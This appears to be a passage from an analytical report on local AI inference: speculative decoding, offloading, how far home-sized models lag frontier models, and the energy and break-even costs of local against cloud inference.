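Nvidia's figures include speculative decoding, which gets around the bandwidth ceiling by producing several tokens for each reading of the weights. It works like this:

1. A small, cheap model, the drafter, guesses the next few tokens.
2. The large model processes all the guesses in one pass, as it would a prompt.
3. The program keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects.
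4. It adds one token from the large model and starts again.

With the standard rule for accepting guesses, each possible output is as likely as if the large model had written it alone, so the method doesn't lower quality. It uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for data from memory.

If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the drafter guesses k tokens, the average number of tokens per pass is

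- (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and k = 7, this comes to 4.2. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* reports averages between 4.2 and 4.7 with seven guesses. The average was 5.2 to 5.7 for coding and 3.4 to 3.7 for creative writing, which is harder to predict. Speed tests on code therefore make the method look faster than it is on less predictable text.

For a dense model, a pass over eight tokens reads about as many bytes as a pass over one. StorageReview measured 13.1 tokens per second for Qwen3.8 27B on a small PC with an RTX Spark chip. Nvidia measured 28.3 with speculative decoding on its RTX Spark laptop, about 2.2 times as fast. The computers and prompts differed, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the gain from speculative decoding.

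Mixture-of-experts models gain less, because the eight tokens may each use different experts. For one token, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt reads about 4.8 GB, including 0.4 GB for the chosen experts. For eight tokens, it may read up to 3.3 GB of experts, and the drafter adds 1 GB, bringing the total to as much as about 8.7 GB.

Those numbers make Nvidia's claim of 84 tokens per second believable. The RTX Spark's bandwidth is probably close to the DGX Spark's 273 GB per second, since the two kinds of machine ran Qwen3.8 27B at similar speeds. At that bandwidth, the ceiling without speculative decoding would be about 57 tokens per second, so the machine would need speculative decoding to reach 84. With it, the machine could make about 31 passes per second and keep at least 5.2 tokens from each, for a ceiling of around 160. Nvidia's figure is about half of that, and other models also reached about half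 of their ceilings in independent tests.

The model barely fits in 24 GB. Nvidia puts its total at 23.8 GB, plus 1.7 GB for the part that processes images. A 24 GB gaming card holds about 25.8 GB in decimal units, which would leave about 2 GB for the overhead in Epoch AI's formula and nothing to spare for images or a second program. A machine with 32 GB or more would leave more room.

### Moving experts to main memory or disk

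When a model is too big for the graphics card's memory, a program can keep some of the weights in the PC's main memory or on its disk and fetch them when needed, which is called offloading. This is very slow for a dense model, because every token needs every weight. A mixture-of-experts model needs only a few experts at a time, and the program can keep the most frequently used ones on the card.

Even so, a small share of slow reading dominates the total time. A model with 10 billion active parameters reads 5.4 GB per token at 4 bits. If everything is on an RTX 5090, the ceiling is about 330 tokens per second. Suppose instead that a fifth of those bytes must come from elsewhere:

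- From main memory, over a link that carries 50 GB per second, they take 22 milliseconds, and the ceiling falls to about 42 tokens per second.
- From a fast disk that reads 7 GB per second, they take 154 milliseconds, and the ceiling falls to about 6.

The program can avoid some of this by having the main processor run the experts stored in main memory, so their weights never cross the link.

Edge0 (2026) claims much better results from a design built around offloading. In November 2026 the company released Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active. According to the company's internal tests, the model generates more than 80 tokens per second on a laptop such as a MacBook Pro and uses at most 29 GB of memory.

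Edge0's reported speed is possible if the weights are in fast memory. The fastest MacBook Pro chip in Aleinikov's comparison reads 614 GB per second, which allows 114 tokens per second if each token requires reading 5.4 GB. Edge0's speed is 70% of that, slightly better than ordinary software achieves, and the model also uses speculative decoding.

The 29 GB peak memory figure is harder to reconcile with the rest of Edge0's description. The company keeps frequently used experts in graphics memory, an expert library of about 40 GB in system memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk. A MacBook's CPU and GPU share one pool of memory, so a 40 GB library can't fit within that peak. Either the 29 GB excludes the library and the machine needs roughly 70 GB in all, or much of the library stays on disk.

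On a PC with a separate graphics card, the main bottleneck is the link between the card and main memory. At 80 tokens per second, each token has 12.5 milliseconds, in which a 50 GB-per-second link can move about 0.6 GB. Without speculative decoding, the card would need to have nearly 90% of each token's weights in its own memory already, or leave the rest to the main processor. Edge0 says it uses both processors, and groups of 64 experts share their two largest matrices, which greatly reduces the data that has to move. The claimed speed is therefore plausible for text that keeps using the same experts, but it could drop sharply for text that doesn't.

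Some of the 145 billion parameters are in tables where the program looks up a few entries per token. If Edge0 stores the vocabulary data at about the same precision as the experts, these tables hold more than half of the parameters. That is a sensible use of a disk, but it makes the total a poor guide to how the model compares with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size.

Edge0 reports that its 35-billion-parameter model writes more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max, using about 2.5 GB of memory. At that speed, the phone's memory bandwidth of 77 GB per second would let it read 2.1 GB per token, enough for nearly 4 billion active parameters at 4 bits. Flash storage is a tighter limit. The whole model would take about 19 GB at 4 bits, so most of it must stay in flash. If the flash reads 4 GB per second, it can supply only about 0.1 GB per token. Nearly everything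 a token needs must therefore already be in the 2.5 GB of memory, which would require an unusually predictable choice of experts or a great deal of sharing between them.

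## How far models on home hardware trail the best

A good 27-billion-parameter model now fits on one gaming card and generates text faster than most people read. Researchers usually compare such models with the best ones by capability lag, the time between a frontier model first reaching a given score and a home-sized model matching it. In mid-2025 the lag for models on one gaming card averaged 6 to 12 months. For 2026 models it is probably about 8 to 12 months, though there is less evidence for this estimate. Home models are much further behind in factual knowledge.

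### Epoch AI's study of gaming cards

Epoch AI published the main study in August 2025. It counted a model as runnable at home if all its weights, stored at 4 bits each, fitted on the best gaming card of the time. It set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, then searched two public leaderboards for the strongest open models within those limits. It used scores from Artificial Analysis where it could, then its own scores, and developers' figures last because they tend to be slightly higher.

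For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the scores of the top home-sized models by release date, and another through those of the top models of any kind. At a given score,

- lag = date when the home line reaches the score − date when the frontier line reaches it.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
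| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (user votes) | 12.4 months |

Straight-line fits ignore the 100% ceiling on percentage scores, but curves that flatten near it gave very similar results. The first three lags agree partly because one comes from an index that included the tests behind the other two. The range "6 to 12 months" is the spread between measures rather than a margin of error, because Epoch AI calculated 90% intervals for the slopes of the lines but not for the lags.

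LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B is a typical case. In July 2025 it scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, 82% on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the index. OpenAI's o1 was the first model to reach all three scores, seven months earlier in December 2024.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because tuning a small model for particular benchmarks makes it appear to catch up sooner than it does. The size limits are also too high for long reasoning answers.

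Other assumptions make the lag look too long. Some users run larger models by storing weights in fewer than 4 bits or keeping some weights in main memory, and Epoch AI thinks counting these setups would shorten the lag modestly. Counting only models that fit entirely on the card also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they need more memory than dense models of the same ability.

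### Why user votes give a longer lag

On the website LMArena, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess, where

- the stronger model's expected share of votes = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating difference ÷ 400)).

The lag is probably longer when users choose the questions, because they can ask about anything, including obscure facts and less common languages, where small models are weak. Developers can also prepare a model for a well-known test much more easily than for every request a user might type.

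Frontier ratings on LMArena rose by only about 80 points a year, so a lag of 12.4 months corresponds to about 83 points. At that difference, users would prefer the frontier model in about 62% of comparisons, but they would still prefer the home model in more than a third, despite its lag of about a year.

Individual models can show the opposite pattern. Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, had the same rating from user votes as OpenAI's o3-mini but scored 43% on GPQA Diamond, compared with o3-mini's 77%. It was less than five months behind the frontier by votes but a year behind by GPQA Diamond. The votes come from people chatting with models, who rarely ask PhD-level physics questions like those in GPQA Diamond.

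The gap has also narrowed a lot, which the average doesn't show. Ratings of home-sized models rose by about 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. In August 2023 one of the best models for a gaming card was 130 points behind GPT-4, but by the end of July 2025 the best one was about 80 points behind the leader. That model has 30 billion parameters and matched the rating of a frontier model from eight months earlier. Some of the progress came from the RTX 5090's extra memory, since the model was slightly over Epoch AI's size limit for the RTX 4090.

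### Home-sized models from 2026

The table roughly updates the estimate of the lag by matching three newer models, each of which fits on a 32 GB card at 4 bits, to the first frontier model that scored at least as high. It uses three measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI.

| Home-sized model | Score | Frontier match | Lag | Plausible range |
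|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters, February 2026 | ECI 144.9 | o3, April 2025 (147.3) | 10 months | 3–14 months |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | MMLU-Pro 85.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 (86%) | 12 months | 10–16 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | GPQA Diamond 89.2% | Between August and December 2025 | about 10 months | 8–12 months |

The first range comes from Epoch AI's interval of 141.0 to 151.4 for the Qwen score. A score of 141.0 would match frontier models from around the start of 2025, while 151.4 would match only Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. The range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because errors in the benchmark data affect both models' scores.

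Gemma's score comes from a fairly weak source, Intelligibberish's blog post *Open-Weight LLM Showdown Week 9* (2026). MMLU-Pro is also a poor test for measuring the lag by now. Most frontier models from December 2024 to August 2025 score between 83% and 87%, so an error of one or two points changes the estimated lag by several months.

The best frontier scores on GPQA Diamond were at or below 87% in August 2025. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own results, lists 92.4% for GPT-5.2 in December. The frontier must have passed the 89.2% scored by Qwen3.8-27B, a home model, between those months. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so the home model's score could easily be off by two points.

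These lags are longer than the seven months the same method gives for EXAONE in 2025. The lag may have grown, but three models and two nearly saturated tests are too little evidence to establish a trend.

### What Qwen3.8-27B can and can't do

Qwen3.8-27B is the strongest case for home models. Only a quarter of its layers use ordinary attention, so an 8-bit KV cache takes about 8.6 GB even at the model's full context of 262,144 tokens. The 4-bit weights and overhead bring the total to around 27 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090.

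Alibaba's Qwen team compared it with its predecessor and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model from February 2026:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 63.4 | 73.0 | 78.2 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing a whole code project) | 36.2 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 24.0 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
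| IFBench (following instructions) | 69.1 | 79.5 | 62.5 |

Opus 4.6 was six months old when Qwen3.8-27B came out, so the lag is more than six months on four of these five tests. Qwen also reports beating Opus on SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark, by 61.7 to 53.4. That comparison isn't fair, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

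In independent testing, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, within one point of GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). A comment on anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* gives 38 for the Qwen model's predecessor. Claude Opus 5 led the index with 61, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

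Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the tests in its index with harder ones. *Qwen3.8 27B*, from Artificial Analysis, lists a score of 20 for the model on the new version, compared with a median of 11 for similar models. The drop from the earlier 52 reflects the harder tests, not a worse model, so the two scores aren't comparable. Neither score shows how far the model trails the best ones without a frontier model's score from the same version of the index.

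Half of that score depends on long reasoning, since the model scores only 10 with reasoning switched off. At full effort it generates about 110,000 tokens per task, which takes 28.8 minutes on servers that produce 64 tokens per second. An RTX 5090 should run at roughly the same speed. The Dell desktop on which StorageReview measured 11 tokens per second would need nearly three hours. A home user may therefore get the same answer as a cloud customer but wait much longer for it.

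Machines with more memory can run larger models. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article, tracks the best open model that a 128 GB MacBook Pro can run. The top score on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a benchmark index has no natural zero, so a score of 20 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10. The 47 is also probably the score of the original model rather than the version compressed to about 2 bits per weight to fit on the laptop.

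### The lag of open models of any size

The shorter lag that news reports often quote, three or four months, is for the best open-weight models of any size, most of which can't run on an ordinary home machine.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag varied a lot, and in 2024 the open model Llama 3.1-405B briefly matched the best closed model.

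Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the leading models by an average of four months, and by 8 points. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is generous because a slightly weaker open model can count as having caught up. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher raises the average to six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. Both suggest that the true lag is longer.

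Cyber skills show a longer lag than general ability:

- In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months. It had previously measured 6 to 10 months for older open models.
- In October Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber skills, 6 to 7 months behind.

AISI's range depends on task length. On short, narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but on longer tasks it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

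These open models are too big for home machines because their developers build them for data centres, where many users share the cost of storing the weights. At 4 bits, GLM-5.2 needs about 400 GB for its weights alone. Holding them would take 13 RTX 5090s or the 512 GB Mac Studio, which costs $22,299. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion parameters and needs over 900 GB, which is too much even for that Mac Studio.

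Still, size explains only the smaller part of the home models' gap. When Qwen 3.5 Flash, a home-sized model, came out in February 2026, it was 11.8 ECI points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model. Kimi K2.5, the best open model of any size, has about a trillion parameters and was 8.4 points behind. The 3.4-point difference between Qwen 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 is within the margin of error.

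### A lag in months and a gap in ability

A lag measures time, while a gap measures how much better the leading model is on the same day. If both groups improve steadily, then roughly

- gap = lag × the frontier's rate of improvement.

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best ECI score rose by 9.4 points, or 1.1 points a month. At that rate, a 10-month lag means a gap of about 11 points, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o in late 2024 and the reasoning model o3-mini.

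If the frontier began to improve twice as fast and home models stayed 10 months behind, they would also improve twice as fast, but the gap would grow to about 22 points. That is about the distance from the original GPT-4 to o3, which OpenAI took two years to cover. Such a speed-up is a real possibility, given how quickly OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen since early 2026.

Whether the gap in capability matters depends on the work. In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was not much better than older models for his everyday questions about cooking, fitness and cars, though he considers it a huge advance for difficult software engineering. Someone who only asks simple questions loses nothing if the best models pull further ahead. For a company whose rivals use the best models, the difference in capability matters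 more than how many months home models are behind.

### Osman's forecast for one gaming card

Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, by late 2027. This would be a new, smaller model, since GLM-5.2 itself would never fit on the card. Osman has an interest in the outcome because he runs Osmantic, a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware.

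His main evidence is the densing law, by which the parameters needed for a given ability halve about every 3.5 months. He puts GLM-5.2 at 744 billion parameters. Getting down to 40 billion, the most that Epoch AI allows for an RTX 5090, requires a 19-fold reduction:

- log₂(744 ÷ 40) = 4.2 halvings, and 4.2 × 3.5 months = 15 months.

So the 18-month forecast is slightly cautious if the law holds, but it is very sensitive to the rate. If the required size halves only every 11 months, the same reduction takes almost four years. Also, the law describes base models on five older benchmarks, which don't test the long coding tasks Osman has in mind.

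Osman's forecast almost came true more than a year early, as measured by the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and in August Qwen3.8-27B scored one point below it with about a twenty-eighth of the parameters. Osman didn't name a test, so nobody can say exactly when his forecast succeeds or fails.

A model small enough for home hardware would trail much larger ones for a long time on a test of obscure facts. By the relationship in Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a model with 40 billion parameters should score about 20 points lower than one with 744 billion. Li found that scores at a fixed size rise by only 1.6 points a year, so models of the smaller size would need more than a decade to close that gap. Even at 4 points a year, the top of Li's interval, they would need five years.

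Osman's own example shows a similar pattern. Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B, which has almost 15 times as many parameters, on some coding tests. The larger model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning, although Osman says the smaller one beats it.

### Pateder's forecast for ordinary laptops

Saagar Pateder forecasts that a model running on a device with 16 GB of memory will match Claude Fable 5 by early 2029. He estimates that a new machine with that much memory costs about $1,000. He assumes that frontier and open models keep improving, that open models trail frontier models by about four months, and that smaller models follow the larger open ones.

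Pateder's forecast is only for equal benchmark scores. He expects equal performance in real use to take another 6 to 12 months, which puts it between mid-2029 and early 2030. Fable 5 was available in 2026, so the forecast implies a lag of more than two years even on benchmarks.

That is much longer than the lag for a 32 GB gaming card, as expected, because a 16 GB laptop also needs memory for its operating system and other programs, which leaves room for perhaps 15 billion parameters at 4 bits. The forecast is therefore less pessimistic about progress than it looks. It is still bold, because Fable 5's main strength is difficult software work, where small errors add up over a long task.

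### What could break the forecasts

Pateder calls his dates conservative because he assumes laptops won't improve. But if the memory shortage continues, a $1,000 machine may come with less memory, or a buyer in 2029 may pay more for the same 16 GB.

A laptop could match Fable 5's score in 2029 and still be too slow for the long jobs that people buy Fable 5 to do. Alderson considers about 30 tokens per second usable for a small local model. At that speed, a 110,000-token task takes about an hour.

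Both forecasts also depend on companies continuing to give away good small models. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B under a standard licence that allows almost any use, but it put limits on the larger Qwen3.8-Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, companies that earn more than $50 million a year from coding assistants or hosted services built on the larger model must ask for a separate licence. If Alibaba and its few competitors sold their small models too, those already on people's machines would keep working, but home users would fall further behind with every new frontier release.

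## Local against cloud inference in energy and money

For the same model, a busy data centre uses far less energy per answer than a laptop or a gaming PC, because it serves many users each time it reads the model's weights. Which is cheaper for the user depends mostly on whether they have to buy the machine. Someone who already owns a good gaming PC can run a 27-billion-parameter model for roughly a fifth of the cloud price or less. A gaming card bought in late 2026 to run models pays for itself only if it generates text for much of the day.

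### Accuracy per watt

The most detailed measurements come from *Intelligence per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI. They tested more than 20 models, each with at most 20 billion active parameters, on about a million queries. Roughly half were prompts that people had typed into ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems in subjects such as mathematics and physics. Another 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions. Every query was a single question with a single answer. Their main measure is

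- accuracy per watt = share of queries answered correctly ÷ average power in watts.

The figures for each year come from the best local model paired with the best local chip. The last column is the success rate divided by the accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B, Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
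| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B, Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B, Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models, measured by the rise in success rate, and 1.7 to better chips, measured by the drop in power from 293 to 171 watts. Accuracy per watt doesn't include speed, so a chip that drew half the power but took three times as long would count as an improvement.

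### Success rates and the 88.7% figure

The study's best-known result is that local models can answer 88.7% of the queries. A query counted as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so to match this a user would need to install all of them and have a way of knowing in advance which one to ask. The best single model answered about 71%.

Picking the best of many answers raises the score even when every answer is a random guess. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it helps explain why the local group beat the best of three frontier models on the exam questions. The 88.7% is also close to the unweighted average of the results on four datasets, so the two multiple-choice sets seem to count for half of it, though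 they contain under 4% of the queries.

For the ChatGPT prompts, which have no single right answer, GPT-4o compared each local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open model. A win or a tie counted as a success, and gpt-oss-120B succeeded on 89% of the prompts, compared with 82% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did better on all three other datasets, so the chat test is probably a poor measure of how far local models trail frontier models.

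Local models did worse on the reasoning problems, which have reference answers. An appendix, apparently using fewer local models, reports that 98.4% of the chat prompts were solved by at least one of them, compared with 63.0% of the reasoning problems. In architecture and engineering, the share was about 41%.

### Watts and joules

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. An electricity bill charges for the energy itself, which is power multiplied by time, so accuracy per joule is the better measure of what an answer costs. (A joule is one watt for one second.)

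The study's small test of longer tasks shows how much the choice matters. It covers 245 tasks that take several steps, such as looking up information with tools or working at a command line. On the command-line tasks, the open model MiniMax-M2.5 performed about equally well on a Mac and on a server with eight H100 chips:

| | Mac (M4 Max) | Server (8 × H100) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 37.5% | 39.7% |
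| Power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per query | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per query | 6,580 J | 2,300 J |

The Mac was 3.7 times better than the server per watt, but it took 11 times as long, so the server was 3 times better per joule. MiniMax-M2.5 succeeded on only 14% of the general-assistant tasks on the Mac and 16% on the server, so the high success rates on single questions don't carry over to longer jobs.

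Phones do well on both measures. A 4-bit Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro drew 9.5 watts and took 37 seconds per query, which comes to about 350 joules. The Mac used 840 joules but took only 3.5 seconds. The phone also had a lower success rate, 38% compared with the Mac's 44.5%, and few people want to wait 37 seconds for a small model to answer.

### Why batching favours the cloud

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the same models on the M4 Max and on Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, one query at a time. The B200 was 1.4 times better per watt and 1.6 to 2.3 times better per joule.

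These ratios are uncertain because the paper's power figures for the Mac are inconsistent. Its results for the Qwen3 models imply that the M4 Max drew about 353 watts, twice as much as for gpt-oss-120B, but the paper also gives 145 watts as the lowest power rating among its main chips. If the Mac drew 145 watts and took just as long, it would match the B200 per joule on Qwen3-8B and beat it per watt.

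Batching makes a much larger difference, because all the requests in a batch share the energy of each reading of the weights. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) splits the energy of a batch into a fixed part, which doesn't depend on the length of the answers, and a part for each generation step. The average is then

- energy per token = (fixed energy + N × energy per step) ÷ (B × N),

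where B is the number of requests in the batch and N is the number of tokens in each answer. A larger batch raises the energy per step, but by much less than it raises the number of tokens.

When the B200 handled 64 requests at once instead of 1, its power draw rose 3.5-fold, from 255 to 883 watts. For Qwen3-8B, the energy per query fell from 6,449 to 548 joules. Together, these changes mean the chip finished about 41 times as many queries per second. Accuracy per joule rose 11- to 12-fold for two dense models and 20-fold for gpt-oss-120B.

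On the M4 Max, the same Qwen3-8B needed about 15,000 joules per query, 28 times as much as on the batched B200. If the Mac drew 145 watts, it would still need 11 times as much. These figures count only the processor, and a data centre also uses energy for cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Even if that doubled the cloud's total, the cloud would still use much less energy per query.

A small office can also batch requests on a gaming card. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on an RTX 5090 with prompts of about 2,000 tokens. Going from 16 to 64 simultaneous requests nearly doubled the card's total speed, from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second, and cut the energy per token by a third, but each user's speed fell by half, from 57.5 to 28.1 tokens per second. Cloud providers face the same trade-off, so those that promise fast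 answers can't always use the most efficient batch size.

### Routing between local and cloud models

A router is a program that decides which model handles each query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. The router could send each query to any of four small models on M4 Max machines, which handled one query at a time, or to Qwen3-235B on an H200 data-centre chip, which handled 16 at once.

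| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The savings are relative to sending every query to Qwen3-235B. The perfect router sent the small models exactly the 80.7% of queries they could answer.

The figures for imperfect routers are optimistic because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. This is why they are almost exactly 80% and 60% of the perfect router's savings. A real router also sometimes gives a small model a question it can't answer. The user then gets a wrong answer, or the system has to detect the error and run the query again, which adds cost.

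Saad-Falcon and colleagues say that most of the saving comes from using smaller models rather than running them locally. If so, running the same small models in the cloud should save at least as much.

The study has in effect already done this test for money. It priced all the models, including the small ones, at what cloud providers charged on the marketplace OpenRouter. The 59% saving therefore leaves out the price of a Mac and its electricity, and is roughly what a customer would save by sending the easy queries to small models in the cloud. The price list has Qwen3-4B at zero, which makes the saving look somewhat larger.

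For energy, the saving is approximately

- share of queries moved × (1 − small model's energy per query ÷ large model's energy per query).

The 80%-accurate router moves 0.8 × 80.7%, or 64.6%, of the queries. This can save 64.3% of the energy only if a small model on a Mac uses about half a percent as much energy as the large model in the data centre. That is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, in which gpt-oss-120B in a batch of 64 on a B200 takes about 540 joules per query, far less than the 15,000 joules that the much smaller Qwen3-8B takes on a Mac. Qwen3-235B is bigger than gpt-oss-120B and ran in smaller batches, but that can't plausibly account for the difference.

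Suppose instead that a small model on a Mac uses 30% as much energy as the batched large model. Routing requests to Macs would then save 45% of the energy. Running the same small models in batches in the cloud would use about 1/28 as much energy as running them on the Macs, raising the saving to about 64%. The full energy saving is therefore possible without local hardware, and would probably be larger.

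Local routing can still relieve data centres that are short of chips or grid connections, since it uses machines that people have already bought. Providers therefore have a good reason to want it, but it doesn't reduce the total energy used.

### Breaking even on a gaming card

The break-even calculation compares the cost of a graphics card with what a cloud provider would charge for the tokens the card can generate. This example uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from April 2026 that fits on one RTX 5090.

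- **Purchase:** $6,599, the lowest November price that Tom's Hardware found, for a card that goes into a PC the buyer already has. It lasts four years and has no resale value.
- **Speed:** 55.3 tokens per second, the average of 19 runs by Hessling, an individual tester who used a 5-bit version and one request at a time. That is about 199,000 tokens an hour.
- **Electricity:** 500 watts for the whole PC at $0.18 per kWh, or $0.09 an hour. Knoop and Holtmann measured up to 390 watts for the card alone.
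- **Cloud price:** $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026. One provider in OpenRouter's *Qwen* listing charged $0.45 and $3.20.

The sum also needs a ratio of input to output. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) assumes two output tokens for every input token. With that ratio, the cloud charges between $2.13 and $3.43 for each million output tokens, including the input that goes with them. An hour of the card's output would therefore cost $0.42 to $0.68 in the cloud, and

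- hours to break even = card price ÷ (cloud price of an hour's output − an hour's electricity).

This comes to between 11,000 and 20,000 hours. How long that takes depends on how much the owner uses the card:

| Time spent generating | Cost per million output tokens | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour a day | $23.10 | 31 to 54 years |
| 8 hours a day, 20 days a month | $4.80 | 6 to 10 years |
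| Day and night | $1.40 | 1.3 to 2.3 years |
| Any amount, card already owned | $0.45 | at once |

The card has to generate text for 8 to 14 hours a day to break even within four years. It would have needed only 2 to 4 hours a day at its launch price of $1,999.

The hours in the table count only the time the card spends generating text. Someone who asks 20 questions a day and gets 500-token answers uses the card for three minutes a day. The same answers would cost $8 to $13 a year in the cloud. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* uses the 8-hour working day in the table but assumes that the machine generates at full capacity throughout, which few offices would manage.

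For somebody who bought the card to play games, the only extra cost of local inference is electricity, and each hour of generating saves $0.33 to $0.59. At an hour a day, that comes to $120 to $215 a year. But leaving the PC on all day to wait for requests can use up most of this saving, because 80 watts of idle power costs about $120 a year.

Agents and automated jobs can keep a card busy for much longer than a person can, and often run several requests at once. If an office ran enough requests together to reach five times Hessling's speed, with the PC drawing 600 watts, the card would pay for itself in one to two years of working days. Speculative decoding would also shorten the payback time by speeding up generation for a single user.

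Knoop and Holtmann's result was more favourable for small businesses. They compared a $2,000 RTX 5090 with GPT-5 nano, a cheap OpenAI model that they considered similar in ability to the small open models they tested. The card would break even after 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but after 24 years at 1 million. If the card costs $6,599, the same formula gives 2.6 years and 79 years.

The paper describes 30 million tokens a day as moderate use, but that averages 347 tokens per second around the clock. Its claim that local inference is 40 to 200 times cheaper than budget cloud models includes only electricity in the local cost. The paper also calculates that the graphics card pays for itself in four days compared with using Claude Opus 4.5, but an open model with 8 billion parameters is no substitute for a frontier model.

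### Cloud prices that keep falling

The break-even times assume that cloud prices stay the same for years. If prices fall, each hour of the card's output replaces a smaller cloud bill. With a steady decline, the total value of everything the card will ever produce is

- a year's output at today's cloud price ÷ ln(yearly factor by which the price falls).

If token prices held steady, a card running day and night would produce $3,700 to $6,000 worth of tokens a year. *The Price of Progress* estimates that open models' prices for a fixed benchmark score have been falling about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the card's output would be worth $2,400 to $3,900 in total, so the card would never pay for itself, even with free electricity. Roodman's figure for all models, a 13-fold fall each year, would make the output worth even less.

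This calculation undervalues the card, because its owner can also download better models. A new model might do the same job with fewer parameters or shorter answers, and the card would then do more work per hour. For such an owner, the right rate is how fast the price of running a model of a given size falls, which has been much slower. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* page lists the newer Qwen3.8-27B at $0.45 for input and $3.00 for output, within the range that providers charged for Qwen3.6-27B. Zhu similarly found that a given model's price falls about 10% a year. At that rate, a card in constant use breaks even after 1.4 to 2.7 years.

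However, a cloud customer could use another open model, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for which Doubleword charges $0.15 and $0.60. If that model does the job equally well, an hour of the card's output replaces only $0.13 of cloud spending, and breaking even takes about 17 years of constant use. At $0.27 per kWh, which Knoop and Holtmann give as the average rate for European businesses, the PC's electricity alone costs as much as the cloud tokens.

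Customers who can wait pay even less. Doubleword halves its output price for Qwen3.8-27B, to $1.50, if the customer agrees to wait up to 24 hours for an answer. Doubleword can then run those requests whenever it has room in a batch.

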